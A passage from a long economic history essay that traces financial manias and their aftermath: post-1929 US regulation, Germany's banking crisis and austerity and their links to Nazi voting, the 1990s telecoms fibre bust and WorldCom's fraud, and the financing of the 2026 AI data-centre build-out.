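| Investment trusts borrowed heavily and bought each other's shares | Investment Company Act, 1940 | Funds faced limits on borrowing and on owning one another |

The Securities Act addressed a real problem. A House committee estimated that about half of the $50 billion of securities sold in the decade after the war had proved worthless. The case for splitting up the banks was weaker. Congress believed that banks had used their affiliates to unload bad bonds on trusting customers, as the Peruvian loans suggested. But the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan later found that bonds sold by bank affiliates defaulted less often than similar bonds sold by independent investment banks.

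Glass-Steagall also created federal deposit insurance, which Roosevelt had at first opposed. About 4,000 banks suspended business in 1933 and 61 in 1934. Suspensions fell partly because the weakest banks had already closed, but also because insurance removed most depositors' reason to run.

The power over margin loans dealt with only part of the danger. Borowiecki and colleagues blame the forced sales of 1929 on brokers who had raised their margin requirements. A permanent minimum margin stops borrowers from starting with a very small stake, but it does not stop brokers from demanding more when the market falls.

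Of all the laws, the holding company act went furthest in dismantling something the boom had built, and it met the most resistance. Samuel Insull's utility group had collapsed in 1932, wiping out the savings of many small investors, but other groups survived and lobbied hard against the act. A Senate inquiry found that the industry had sent members of Congress telegrams signed with names copied from city directories. The act passed anyway and allowed at most two layers of holding company above a power supplier.

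### Germany's inflation, loans and slump

Germany's hyperinflation was part of an earlier crisis. The government had paid for the First World War largely by borrowing, and afterwards printed money to cover its deficits. The printing got out of control in 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr and the government supported workers who refused to cooperate with them. By November a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. A new currency ended the inflation within weeks. Adolf Hitler tried and failed to seize power in Munich that November.

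The Nazis won only 2.8% of the vote in 1928, more than four years after prices had stabilised, and prices were falling during their rise. *Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) also tested whether memories of the inflation helped the party. It found that towns that had voted for a small party of people whose savings the inflation had destroyed did not swing more to the Nazis after the banking crisis. The inflation probably mattered indirectly, because it had left German banks with little capital of their own and had made voters and officials afraid of printing money.

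Germany's recovery after 1924 relied on American loans. The 1924 Dawes Plan set a lighter schedule for the reparations Germany owed the victors and came with an international loan. American investors then bought bonds from German companies, states and cities. Germany used some of the dollars to pay reparations to France and Britain, which used them to repay their own war debts to the United States. Germany could keep making these payments only while new loans arrived.

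New American lending fell from 1928, as rising interest rates and the boom on Wall Street drew money home. According to *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021), Germany's economy had already peaked that year because investment was falling, so the loss of foreign money may have done more to deepen the slump than to start it. After 1930 no level of German government could borrow abroad. Industrial output eventually fell by 40%, and by 1933 six million people, a third of the workforce, were unemployed.

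Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, responded by balancing the budget. He used the president's emergency powers to raise taxes, cut civil servants' pay and exclude people from unemployment benefits. He hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to end reparations. National spending fell by 30% in cash terms between 1930 and 1932, but only by 14% after adjusting for prices, which implies that prices fell by almost a fifth.

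### Towns that depended on Danatbank

The banking crisis made the slump much worse. In May 1931 Austria's largest bank, Creditanstalt, failed, and foreigners began to withdraw their deposits from Germany. Nordwolle, a large German textile firm, then turned out to have hidden its losses in a Dutch company. Nordwolle owed Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, an amount equal to 80% of the bank's equity (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses).

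The central bank was short of gold and could do little to help. France might have lent to it, but the two governments were quarrelling over Germany's plan for a customs union with Austria. Danatbank failed in July and set off a general run. The government closed the banks, and Germany in effect left the gold standard.

Economic historians still dispute whether reckless banks or the government's foreign policy is more to blame. Doerr and colleagues found no sign that Danatbank had lent more carelessly than its large rivals, so they could compare towns that happened to depend on it with towns that did not. To measure how much each town depended on Danatbank, they used the locations of its branches and records of which banks paid out dividends for 5,610 companies. Of the 209 towns and cities in the study, 46% had a Danatbank branch or above-average links to the bank.

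Between September 1930 and July 1932 the Nazi vote rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points in these towns. It rose by 2.9 points more in the towns linked to Danatbank, after allowing for population, religion, the share of manual workers and the province. The two groups had not diverged in any earlier election since 1924, so the extra rise is unlikely to reflect an existing trend.

Incomes in the linked towns also fell by about 8 percentage points more than elsewhere, on top of an average decline of 14%. Yet the lost income accounts for only about a tenth of the extra Nazi votes. Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis and did similar economic damage but did not produce a similar surge in Nazi votes. The most likely reason is propaganda, as Nazi newspapers blamed the catastrophe on Danatbank's manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, who was Jewish and well known.

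The results for local antisemitism support this explanation. In towns where antisemitic parties had won votes before 1914, a link to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain, compared with 1.9 points in other towns. Splitting the towns by history of pogroms gave almost the same result. After 1933 the linked towns also had more attacks on synagogues, higher rates of deportation and more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

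Since fewer than half of the towns had links to Danatbank, the 2.9 points average about 1.3 points across all of them, or 8% of the average Nazi gain. The true effect of the banking crisis was probably larger, because the run closed banks throughout the country and a comparison between towns cannot measure damage that they all shared.

### Austerity and the vote

The crisis cannot explain the Nazis' first breakthrough, which came ten months before it.

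| Election | Nazi vote | Communist vote | Since the previous election |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.8% | 10.6% | Recovery with foreign loans |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 13.1% | Slump; first austerity decree in July 1930 |
| July 1932 | 37.4% | 14.3% | More austerity; banking crisis |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 16.9% | Austerity eases; first signs of recovery |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 12.3% | Hitler becomes chancellor; violence against opponents |

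Galofré-Vilà and colleagues studied whether austerity was linked to the Nazi vote in the last four of these elections, using data from about 100 cities and 1,000 districts. They compared each city with itself over time, allowing for unemployment and local economic activity. When a city's spending fell by one standard deviation (the typical gap from the average), its Nazi vote rose by 0.42 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error from 0.15 to 0.68. A similar rise in a district's income tax rate went with an increase of only about 0.1 standard deviations.

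Cities in the worst economic trouble had to cut the most, so the slump itself, rather than the cuts, may explain the Nazi votes. The study tests for this in two ways. First, it isolates the cuts that resulted from cities' reliance on national government money in 1929, because Brüning's cuts hit the more reliant cities harder regardless of local economic conditions. This gave a slightly larger effect. Second, it compares neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which shared an economy but had separate budgets. The side with more austerity also had more Nazi votes.

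Cuts in health and welfare spending had the strongest link to the Nazi vote. The study suggests that suffering explains this link, because cities where more people died also moved further towards the party. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because the study also reports that death rates began to rise quickly only after 1932, when the Nazis were already the largest party. Anger about lost benefits and higher taxes would have affected votes sooner.

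After Brüning's last austerity decree, in December 1931, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that "this emergency decree will help my party to victory". Brüning's defenders argue that he had little choice, since Germany could not borrow and had promised to stay on the gold standard. That defence is stronger for 1930 than for late 1931, when Brüning issued two more austerity decrees even though Germany had in effect been off gold since July.

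### Which voters moved

High unemployment and a high Nazi vote came at the same time, but local totals cannot prove that the unemployed elected Hitler, because the ballot was secret. If 30% of a district's voters were unemployed and 40% voted Nazi, every unemployed voter might have chosen the Nazis, or all the Nazi votes might have come from the other voters, about 57% of whom would then have chosen the party.

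King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, used statistical methods designed to estimate how different groups voted. They concluded that the voters hurt most by the Depression, and most likely to oppose the government, fell into separate groups with different interests. The unemployed mostly turned to the Communists, whom they saw as the workers' party. Voters who still had a living but feared losing it, such as shopkeepers and other self-employed people, moved more towards the Nazis.

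The researchers, quoted in Swissinfo's *Vote for Hitler “normal” in economic context*, say that most social groups swung to the Nazis by roughly the same amount. They describe this as a normal reaction to terrible economic conditions, in which voters abandon the governing parties and then try increasingly extreme opponents. They take the groups that moved more or less than average as evidence that the Nazis did not draw equally on everyone. Doerr and colleagues still call the Nazis a "catch-all" movement, which is compatible with this finding because a party can win votes from every group and still do better with some.

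The results on austerity fit this pattern. Tax increases helped the Nazis most in rural districts and in places with many self-employed people and civil servants. These voters paid more tax or lost pay, but few of them were out of work.

The Wilson Quarterly (2009) gives two reasons why Catholic areas supported Hitler less. The Catholic church strongly discouraged its members from voting Nazi, and it ran relatively well-funded welfare programmes. The second reason suggests that welfare could make voters less likely to support extremists, but the church's instructions and its charity reached the same people, so their effects are hard to separate.

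### Did other countries follow Germany?

de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, studied 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. They counted votes for parties that wanted to overthrow the political system. On average these parties won less than 4% before the Depression and almost 11% at their best election afterwards. Picking each party's best result exaggerates the rise, but the direction is clear. The far right gained much more than the Communists, who were denouncing moderate socialists as their main enemy and so made few allies.

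A single bad year had little effect on the far-right vote, which responded to growth over three years or more, and then only slightly. Where the far right already had some support, it gained 1.75 points when three-year growth was about 13 percentage points lower. In Germany, three-year growth fell from 18% in 1928 to −16% in 1932. By this estimate, that should have added 4.7 points to the far-right vote, but the vote rose by about 40 points.

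Defeat in the First World War and the lack of democracy before 1914 help explain the gap between the predicted and actual far-right gains in Germany. After 1929 the far right gained more than 8 points in countries that had lost the war, even leaving out Germany, and 2.5 points in those that had won or stayed neutral. In countries that had been democracies before 1914, it gained less than 1.5 points, and there was almost no link between the economy and the far-right vote. Accounting for prewar democracy raises the predicted gain for Germany to 7.8 points. That is over 40% of the actual increase if two older nationalist parties are also counted as far right, because much of the Nazi gain then becomes a shift of votes within the far right.

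The study found no consistent effect from religious or ethnic divisions or from a powerful landowning class, though historians of Germany often stress both. The electoral system had a weaker but more consistent effect. Extremists won fewer seats where a party needed a larger share of the vote to enter parliament.

The effects of war defeat and a short democratic history are hard to separate because several countries, including Germany, had both. Italy helps a little, since it was on the winning side and its democracy still collapsed, years before the Depression. The United States had an old democracy and had won the war, and its elections left little room for small parties. It could therefore have a slump as deep as Germany's with little danger of an extremist government, though Roosevelt's policies may also have helped keep voters within the two main parties.

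### Financial crises and the far right since 1870

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) is the most extensive comparison, covering 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, far-right parties increased their vote by about 30%, from roughly 6% of all votes to somewhat under 10%. The far left did not gain consistently. The far-right figures start in 1919 because earlier parties are too hard to classify.

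Their main finding is that ordinary recessions do not have this effect. The finding is weaker for the 1930s than for later decades, based on their estimates of the rise in the far-right vote after five years.

| Period | Recession with a financial crisis | Ordinary recession | Severe slump without a financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–2014 | 33% | 8% | 12% |
| 1919–1938 | 38% | 22% | 26% |
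| 1950–2014 | 36% | 9% | 29% |

Between the wars, the far right gained after every kind of downturn, and the differences between them are too small to be statistically reliable. The interwar results also depend heavily on Germany and Italy. Since 1950, the far right has clearly gained more after financial crises than after ordinary recessions. It is unclear whether it has also gained more than after other severe slumps, because there have been few of them and the estimate is very imprecise. The evidence for a special role for financial crises is therefore stronger in recent history than in the 1930s, where the best evidence remains the comparison of German towns.

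Funke and colleagues suggest why a financial crisis might anger voters more than other recessions. People may accept a recession caused by war or an oil shock as bad luck, but blame a banking crisis on politicians and bankers who could have prevented it. Bank rescues are unpopular, and disputes between creditors and debtors can turn bitter. The researchers did not test these explanations. The first one fits both the Pecora hearings, where blame led to legislation, and the Nazi campaign against Goldschmidt, where it led to persecution.

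Financial crises have also made countries harder to govern. Since 1950, governing parties have lost an average of 4.4 percentage points in the five years after a crisis, while parliaments have gained about one party. Neither effect was visible before the Second World War. Street protests rose from about 1.2 incidents a year to nearly 3.

The recent cases also have possible causes other than the economy. Bruegel's research summary, *The predictability of political extremism*, cites Matt Golder's 2003 study of western Europe between 1970 and 2000, which found that unemployment helped right-wing populists only where there were many immigrants. As in the German result on antisemitism, economic trouble had most effect where parties had a minority to blame. Another study the summary cites, of rich countries between 1970 and 2002, links a one-point fall in growth to a one-point rise in the right-wing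 and nationalist vote, even without a financial crisis.

Most of these effects are temporary. The increase in the far-right vote peaks about five years after a crisis and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the eighth year. German voters had no chance to change their minds, because by July 1933, two years after Danatbank failed, the Nazis had banned every other party.

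## The internet and telecoms boom of the 1990s

In the late 1990s Americans again rushed to buy shares in a new technology, this time under some of the rules Congress wrote after 1929. Since 1974 the Federal Reserve had required buyers to put down at least half the price of a share. Margin loans peaked at about $280 billion in March 2000, roughly 2% of the value of American shares, compared with 18% in the autumn of 1929.

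Two booms happened at the same time. Investors bought shares in internet companies such as online shops and web portals, most of which had little debt. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet companies rented capacity on these networks, and telecoms companies used forecasts of internet growth to justify building more.

Business spending on computers, software and communications equipment rose from about 3% of GDP in the early 1990s to nearly 5% in 2000. A Federal Reserve paper, *Financing of Publicly-Traded "New Economy" Firms in the United States* (Antoniewicz, 2001), estimates that technology and telecoms companies accounted for 23% of the growth in American companies' capital spending between 1995 and 2000, even without counting software.

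### Internet shares

In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Fed, asked in a speech whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. According to The Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble*, markets fell around the world but reached new records within months. The Nasdaq stood at about 1,300 when Greenspan spoke. It peaked at 5,048 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen 78%, to 1,114, by October 2002. Greenspan was right that prices were high, but anyone who sold because of his warning missed more than three years of gains. The Nasdaq did not pass its 2000 peak until April 2015 or, adjusted for inflation, until early 2018.

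A typical internet company raised its first money from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young businesses, and then sold shares to the public. In 1999 newly listed American shares rose by an average of about 70% on their first day of trading.

Antoniewicz followed 35 listed internet companies. Their shares were worth $415 billion at the end of 1999 and $235 billion a year later, but their debts came to only about $13 billion, so shareholders bore most of the losses. The companies raised more from bonds than from public share sales, though Amazon and PSINet, an internet provider, did much of that borrowing, and the figures leave out venture capital. The 35 companies lost nearly $9 billion from their operations in 2000. In the second half of that year, none sold new shares to the public, and they survived by spending their cash.

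### Deregulation and the hundred-day claim

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local phone, long-distance and cable television companies enter each other's markets. It also made the established local phone companies rent parts of their networks to newcomers on regulated terms. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and attribute it to the new rules and new technology, which made demand very hard to forecast.

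*Who Killed Telecom*, from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, caused the bust by bringing in too many firms. That may explain why so many small companies entered local phone markets. It explains the building of long-distance cable less well, because newcomers there mostly built their own networks instead of renting.

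Many of the builders also believed a false figure for the growth of internet traffic. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published an estimate that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. It credited the figure to UUNET, a large internet network owned by the phone company WorldCom. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, which was building a national fibre network, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He concluded that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand.

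Odlyzko, who then worked at AT&T's research laboratory, used public data in *Internet growth* to test the claim that traffic was doubling every three months. The main American internet network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. At the claimed rate, traffic would have grown 16-fold each year, or almost 17 million-fold by the end of 2000. Spread over a generous 500 million users, that would have been about 1.5 million bits a second for each person, day and night. Most people had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits a second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

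Traffic had grown that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996. Before and after, it roughly doubled each year. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) adds that by 1998–2000 the WorldCom and UUNET claims seemed to be about capacity rather than traffic. Mike O'Dell, the UUNET engineer credited with the original figure, wrote at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. Capacity depends on how much a network's owner builds, so its growth is not evidence of demand.

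### Capacity grows 500-fold

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold. New equipment could also send many colours of light down one strand at once, which raised the capacity of each strand about a hundredfold. Together these multiplied potential capacity by about 500, according to Odlyzko in *What caused the telecom crash*. Demand grew only about fourfold, because most of the traffic came from phone calls and private business lines, which grew much more slowly than the internet.

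The table works this out from Odlyzko's estimates of capacity and growth rates at the end of 1997, assuming that those rates continued.

| Use of long-distance networks | Share of capacity, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size four years later (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private business lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Phone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

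If internet traffic had doubled every three months, it would have grown more than 6,000-fold, and even 500 times the capacity would have been far too little. The companies' plans made sense if that growth rate was right. Odlyzko faults them for ignoring readily available evidence that it was wrong, much as he faults the railway investors of 1845.

Each company also planned as though it would be the main supplier on its routes. Digging trenches is much of the cost of a fibre network, and extra strands are cheap, so each company laid far more than it needed. Gerena quotes a consultant who remembered companies laying fibre "next to what was put there last month" in Washington, DC, where the mayor eventually suspended the digging.

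American telecoms companies spent over $100 billion on fibre in the late 1990s, about 1% of a year's GDP and a much smaller share than Britain spent on railways in 1847 alone. One of Level 3's founders recalls in IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) that the company was spending about $110 million a week on its network.

Mark (2002) reports in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* that the price of capacity between major American and European cities fell about 70% a year for three years. That is a total fall of about 97%, so a carrier needed to sell about 37 times as much capacity to keep its revenue steady.

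Even a company that forecast demand well could fail. Global Crossing, which laid a cable across the Atlantic, planned on demand doubling each year, which was about right. But it also assumed that rivals would struggle to get cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors who expected much faster growth got them anyway, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002.

### Suppliers that lent to their customers

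Equipment makers helped finance the newcomers by lending them money to buy equipment, a practice called vendor financing. It lets a supplier report a sale before any outside money has come in. Suppose equipment that cost $70 million to make sells for $100 million, and the supplier lends the buyer the whole price. The supplier reports a $30 million profit, although it has paid out $70 million and received nothing. If the buyer fails and the supplier recovers only $14 million, it loses $56 million on the deal.

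Equipment makers that lent to their customers could recover little when those customers failed. Nortel, a Canadian equipment maker, extended $150 million in credit to NETtel Communications, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. The highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. It committed $5.7 billion in credit to customers in 2000, and Nortel had $4.1 billion in such commitments at the end of that year. Treasury & Risk (2002) describes a sales team at Lucent that ignored warnings about customers' credit because Wall Street wanted revenue to keep growing at double-digit rates. Lucent lent about $700 million to Winstar, a young phone company. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, it sued Lucent for $10 billion, alleging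 that Lucent had broken their agreement, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported.

These loans were dangerous because the borrowers and the lender depended on the same boom. When investors stopped funding new phone companies, Lucent lost sales and loan repayments at the same time. Some critics see a similar risk in Nvidia's investments in AI companies that buy its chips.

Vendor financing probably explains only part of Lucent's decline. Antoniewicz estimates that Lucent had lent customers about $2 billion by the end of 2000, compared with revenue of $38.3 billion in 1999. It set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over its next two financial years, but it lost much more when customers stopped ordering. By 2006, when the French company Alcatel took it over, its revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion and its staff from 153,000 to 29,800, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise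 and Demise of Lucent Technologies*.

### WorldCom

WorldCom began as a small long-distance phone company in Mississippi. Lyke and Jickling (2002) report in *WorldCom*, a briefing for Congress, that takeovers raised its revenue from $154 million in 1990 to $39.2 billion in 2001. Its purchase of MCI in 1998 made it the country's second-largest long-distance carrier. WorldCom paid for much of this expansion with its own shares, so it could keep growing this way only while its share price stayed high.

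Between 1996 and 2000, the bank Salomon Smith Barney let WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, buy almost a million shares in other companies just before the shares began trading. Congressional investigators wanted to know whether the bank had offered them to keep WorldCom's business.

By 2000 long-distance prices were falling, and regulators opposed WorldCom's next big merger, with its rival Sprint. WorldCom's largest cost was the fees it paid to use other companies' networks. From 2001 executives recorded part of this ordinary expense as capital spending, as though the company had bought a long-lived asset. A $100 million fee lowers that year's profit by $100 million if it is recorded as an expense, but by only $10 million if it is spread over ten years.

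WorldCom shifted about $3.85 billion of fees in this way in 2001 and early 2002. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, defended the treatment, arguing that WorldCom was paying for spare capacity it would need later.

Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's internal auditor, discovered the entries in May 2002, and the company announced them on 25 June. The SEC (2002) sued it for fraud the next day. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July with $41 billion of debt and, according to PBS NewsHour's *WorldCom Files for Largest Bankruptcy in U.S. History* (2002), more than $107 billion of assets. In August it admitted to another $3.8 billion of false accounting. The company warned that it might have to write off $50.6 billion of goodwill (the amount it had paid for other companies above the value of their assets) and other intangible assets.

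As with George Hudson's railways, the fraud hid WorldCom's decline but did not cause it. The share price had already fallen from $64.50 in mid-1999 to less than $2 before the announcement. Within days of the bankruptcy, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts. Ebbers went to prison. The company left bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI, and Verizon agreed to buy it the following year.

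### Defaults and dark fibre

American telecoms carriers defaulted on about $2 billion of high-risk bonds in 1999 and $5.8 billion in 2000, Antoniewicz reports. In early 2001 they were defaulting at an annual rate of $14.6 billion. By November 2000 investors wanted about 12 percentage points more interest on such bonds than on US government debt. Many of the weaker carriers had sold bonds that paid no cash interest for the first few years, which is close to what Minsky meant by Ponzi finance. The first cash interest payments on these bonds would begin in 2003.

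More than 60 telecoms companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, according to the Communications of the ACM. Noam (2006) estimates that telecoms companies worldwide had built up over $1 trillion of debt, that their shares lost $4 trillion of value and that their capital spending halved.

Estimates of how much fibre was in use after the bust vary because they measure different things. In March 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers had "lit" 35% of their fibre, meaning they had attached the equipment to use it, and that average traffic was 3% of the lit capacity. Many people took the 3% figure to mean that 97% of the fibre was idle. A year later Merrill Lynch counted backup capacity as well and put average use at 10.7%. TeleGeography, a research firm quoted in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, estimated that only 10% of fibres carried traffic and that carriers had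 switched on only 10% of the channels in those fibres.

Some idle capacity is normal. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) reports that average use had historically been about 15% of capacity, because engineers build networks to handle the busiest moments. From this, one fibre maker calculated that carriers would run short by the winter of 2002, and the head of the industry's trade association warned that some callers would get no dial tone. The shortage did not come, because carriers still had unused fibre they could put into service, and they laid little new cable for most of the next decade.

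### A mild recession and a housing boom

The recession lasted from March to November 2001, and output fell by well under 1%. It was mild mainly because shareholders and bondholders, not banks, had financed most of the boom. According to Antoniewicz, the weaker telecoms carriers raised about $120 billion between 1995 and 2000. Just over half came from bonds, about a quarter from banks and other lenders, and the rest from shares. She calculated the share from banks and other lenders by subtracting bonds from total borrowing, so it is approximate.

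Pension funds, insurers and mutual funds held many of the bonds. A fund passes its losses on bonds to its savers, but unlike Jay Cooke's bank in 1873, it has no depositors who can all demand their money back the next morning. Banks also tightened their lending to telecoms companies in the second half of 2000, before most of the defaults.

The Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and the government sent out tax rebates that summer. Consumers kept buying cars and houses, which offset much of the fall in business investment. But employment kept falling until the summer of 2003, by about 2.7 million jobs in all, and did not recover until early 2005.

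The Fed cut rates again, to 1%, in June 2003. National house prices rose by more than half between early 2002 and mid-2006, and the fall that followed caused the banking crisis of 2008. John Taylor, a Stanford economist, argued in 2007 that the Fed had kept rates well below what its past behaviour implied, and that setting them as it had in the past would have prevented much of the boom in house-building.

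Ben Bernanke, by then chairman of the Fed, replied in 2010 that differences in monetary policy explained only about 5% of the differences in house price growth between rich countries, and blamed looser lending standards instead. Low rates probably contributed, since cheap mortgages bring in more buyers. But some of the worst mortgage lending came after the Fed began raising rates in June 2004, which supports Bernanke's emphasis on lending standards.

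### The networks and the survivors

Buyers got the networks cheaply. According to Caslon Analytics, the OECD estimates that American companies sold foreign buyers over $30 billion of international telecoms infrastructure for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. The new owners could charge low prices because they didn't have to earn back what the builders had spent. Much of the fibre lay unused until the early 2010s, when video streaming took up much of the surplus. Some of it probably never carried traffic, because better fibre came onto the market. But companies had often buried empty pipes beside the cable, and some carriers later pulled the newer fibre through them.

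Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, at more than $500 billion. It wrote off about $2.2 billion of unsold goods and parts in 2001, and its shares fell almost 90%. By 2005 its yearly sales were higher than during the boom, and by 2025 they were about three times their 2000 level. Its share price did not pass its 2000 peak until December 2025. Investors who bought at the peak therefore waited 25 years to get their money back, not counting dividends, even if they had correctly predicted the growth of the internet and picked one of its main suppliers.

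Amazon's shares fell 94% between December 1999 and September 2001. Antoniewicz notes that in early 2001 some analysts doubted Amazon could keep losing money and still pay the interest on its $2.1 billion of debt. It had raised several hundred million dollars from European bond buyers in February 2000, a few weeks before the Nasdaq peaked, and that money helped it last until its first full-year profit in 2003. Its shares passed their 1999 high in 2009. The online toy shop eToys had also borrowed from bond investors and defaulted on $150 million in March 2001.

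## The AI build-out and how it is paid for

In 2001, some analysts worried about Amazon's $2.1 billion of debt. By March 2026, the company had $119 billion of long-term debt and was the biggest spender in the AI boom. Most of the money goes into data centres, large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Analysts call Amazon, Microsoft, Meta (which owns Facebook), Alphabet (which owns Google) and the software company Oracle "hyperscalers" because they run data centres on a vast scale.

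### Spending and its share of GDP

The 2026 plans in the table come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular tally of what the four largest spenders report. The 2025 figures come from the companies' own accounts.

| Company | 2025 | 2026, as planned in October | Increase (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131bn | $220bn | 68% |
| Alphabet | $91bn | $195–205bn | 120% |
| Microsoft | $118bn | $170bn | 44% |
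| Meta | $72bn | $135–145bn | 94% |
| Total | about $410bn | $720–740bn | 77% |

The 2026 total is nearly three times the 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total at up to $828 billion when a fifth company is included. Fitzgerald thinks the first four could spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

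Forecasts have risen quickly too. In December 2025 analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion, according to that month's *Financial Stability Report* from the Bank of England (2026).

The next table compares the four companies' spending with the earlier booms, based on American GDP of roughly $31 trillion in 2025 and $32 trillion in 2026.

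| Boom | What the figure counts | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1847 | Railways | 6.7% |
| United States, early 1870s | Railways | nearly 5% |
| United States, 1925 | All non-residential building | 7.1% |
| United States, 2000 | All business spending on computers, software and communications equipment | nearly 5% |
| United States, 2025 | Four AI spenders | about 1.3% |
| United States, 2026 | Four AI spenders | about 2.3% |

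The comparison is rough. The 1925 and 2000 figures cover every business in the country, while the AI figures leave out Oracle, smaller cloud companies and power suppliers. But the four companies build partly abroad, and some of their investment has little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of investment. Even so, relative to the economy, the AI build-out is clearly smaller than the railway manias and larger than the fibre boom, which cost about 1% of a year's GDP over several years.

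AI equipment also wears out faster. A railway embankment lasts for generations, but Alphabet expects to use its servers and network equipment for six years, and these make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure. If the other three companies spend in the same proportions, replacing the servers and network equipment all four bought in 2026 would cost about $80 billion a year indefinitely.

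### More than $3 trillion of commitments

The companies have also signed contracts that commit them to years of spending. In October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of these commitments at the five hyperscalers (Stanciuc 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count, splits the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases.

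Alphabet has promised to spend more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, under contracts that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta has promised to spend more than $800 billion. Almost half of that is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, with payments spread over up to 30 years.

Some of these commitments have nothing to do with data centres, such as those for Meta's consumer devices and the content that Alphabet and Amazon license. The count also leaves out existing debt and leases already running. In November the Bank of England made a wider estimate of just over $4 trillion, which also includes debt already issued, guarantees and backup credit lines (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

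Companies can resell some of what they have agreed to buy, such as electricity, but a long lease is harder to get out of. The rent is still due in full when revenue falls, as was the bond interest that ruined American railways in the 1870s.

### Revenue against spending

Demand for AI is strong. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported fast cloud growth in October (Miller 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Microsoft trimmed its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. In 2001, by contrast, most of the new fibre had no traffic to carry.

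Whether revenue can grow fast enough to pay for the equipment is a separate question. As a rough calculation, suppose the companies spend $730 billion in 2026, with 65% going to servers that last six years and the rest to buildings that last 20. To recover the money with a 10% return, they would need to earn about $140 billion a year from these assets, after paying for electricity and staff. If the servers lasted only three years, they would need about $220 billion a year.

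Under the same assumptions, and with a trillion dollars spent in 2027, the investment from 2025 through 2027 would require about $400 billion a year by 2028. For comparison, Amazon's cloud business had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025 and Google's about $59 billion, while Microsoft's Azure had $75 billion in the year to June 2025. Together that is roughly $260 billion before costs, much of it from ordinary computing services.

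The calculation is harsh in that it assigns all of the spending to new business, though some of the equipment supports products that already make money, such as search and advertising. The companies do not report AI revenue separately, so outsiders cannot divide the spending precisely.

AI developers' revenue is growing much faster than the cloud companies'. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. Adding these sums to cloud revenue would count some money twice, since both companies pay the cloud companies for computing.

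Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. Reaching a trillion dollars would take growth of 20% to 41% a year from the 2025 level, depending on the date. British railway investors in 1845 seem to have expected revenue to rise tenfold in about seven years, but it rose two and a half times. Amazon's cloud business has a long record of fast growth, which the new railways lacked, but the increase Jassy forecasts is enormous for a company of that size.

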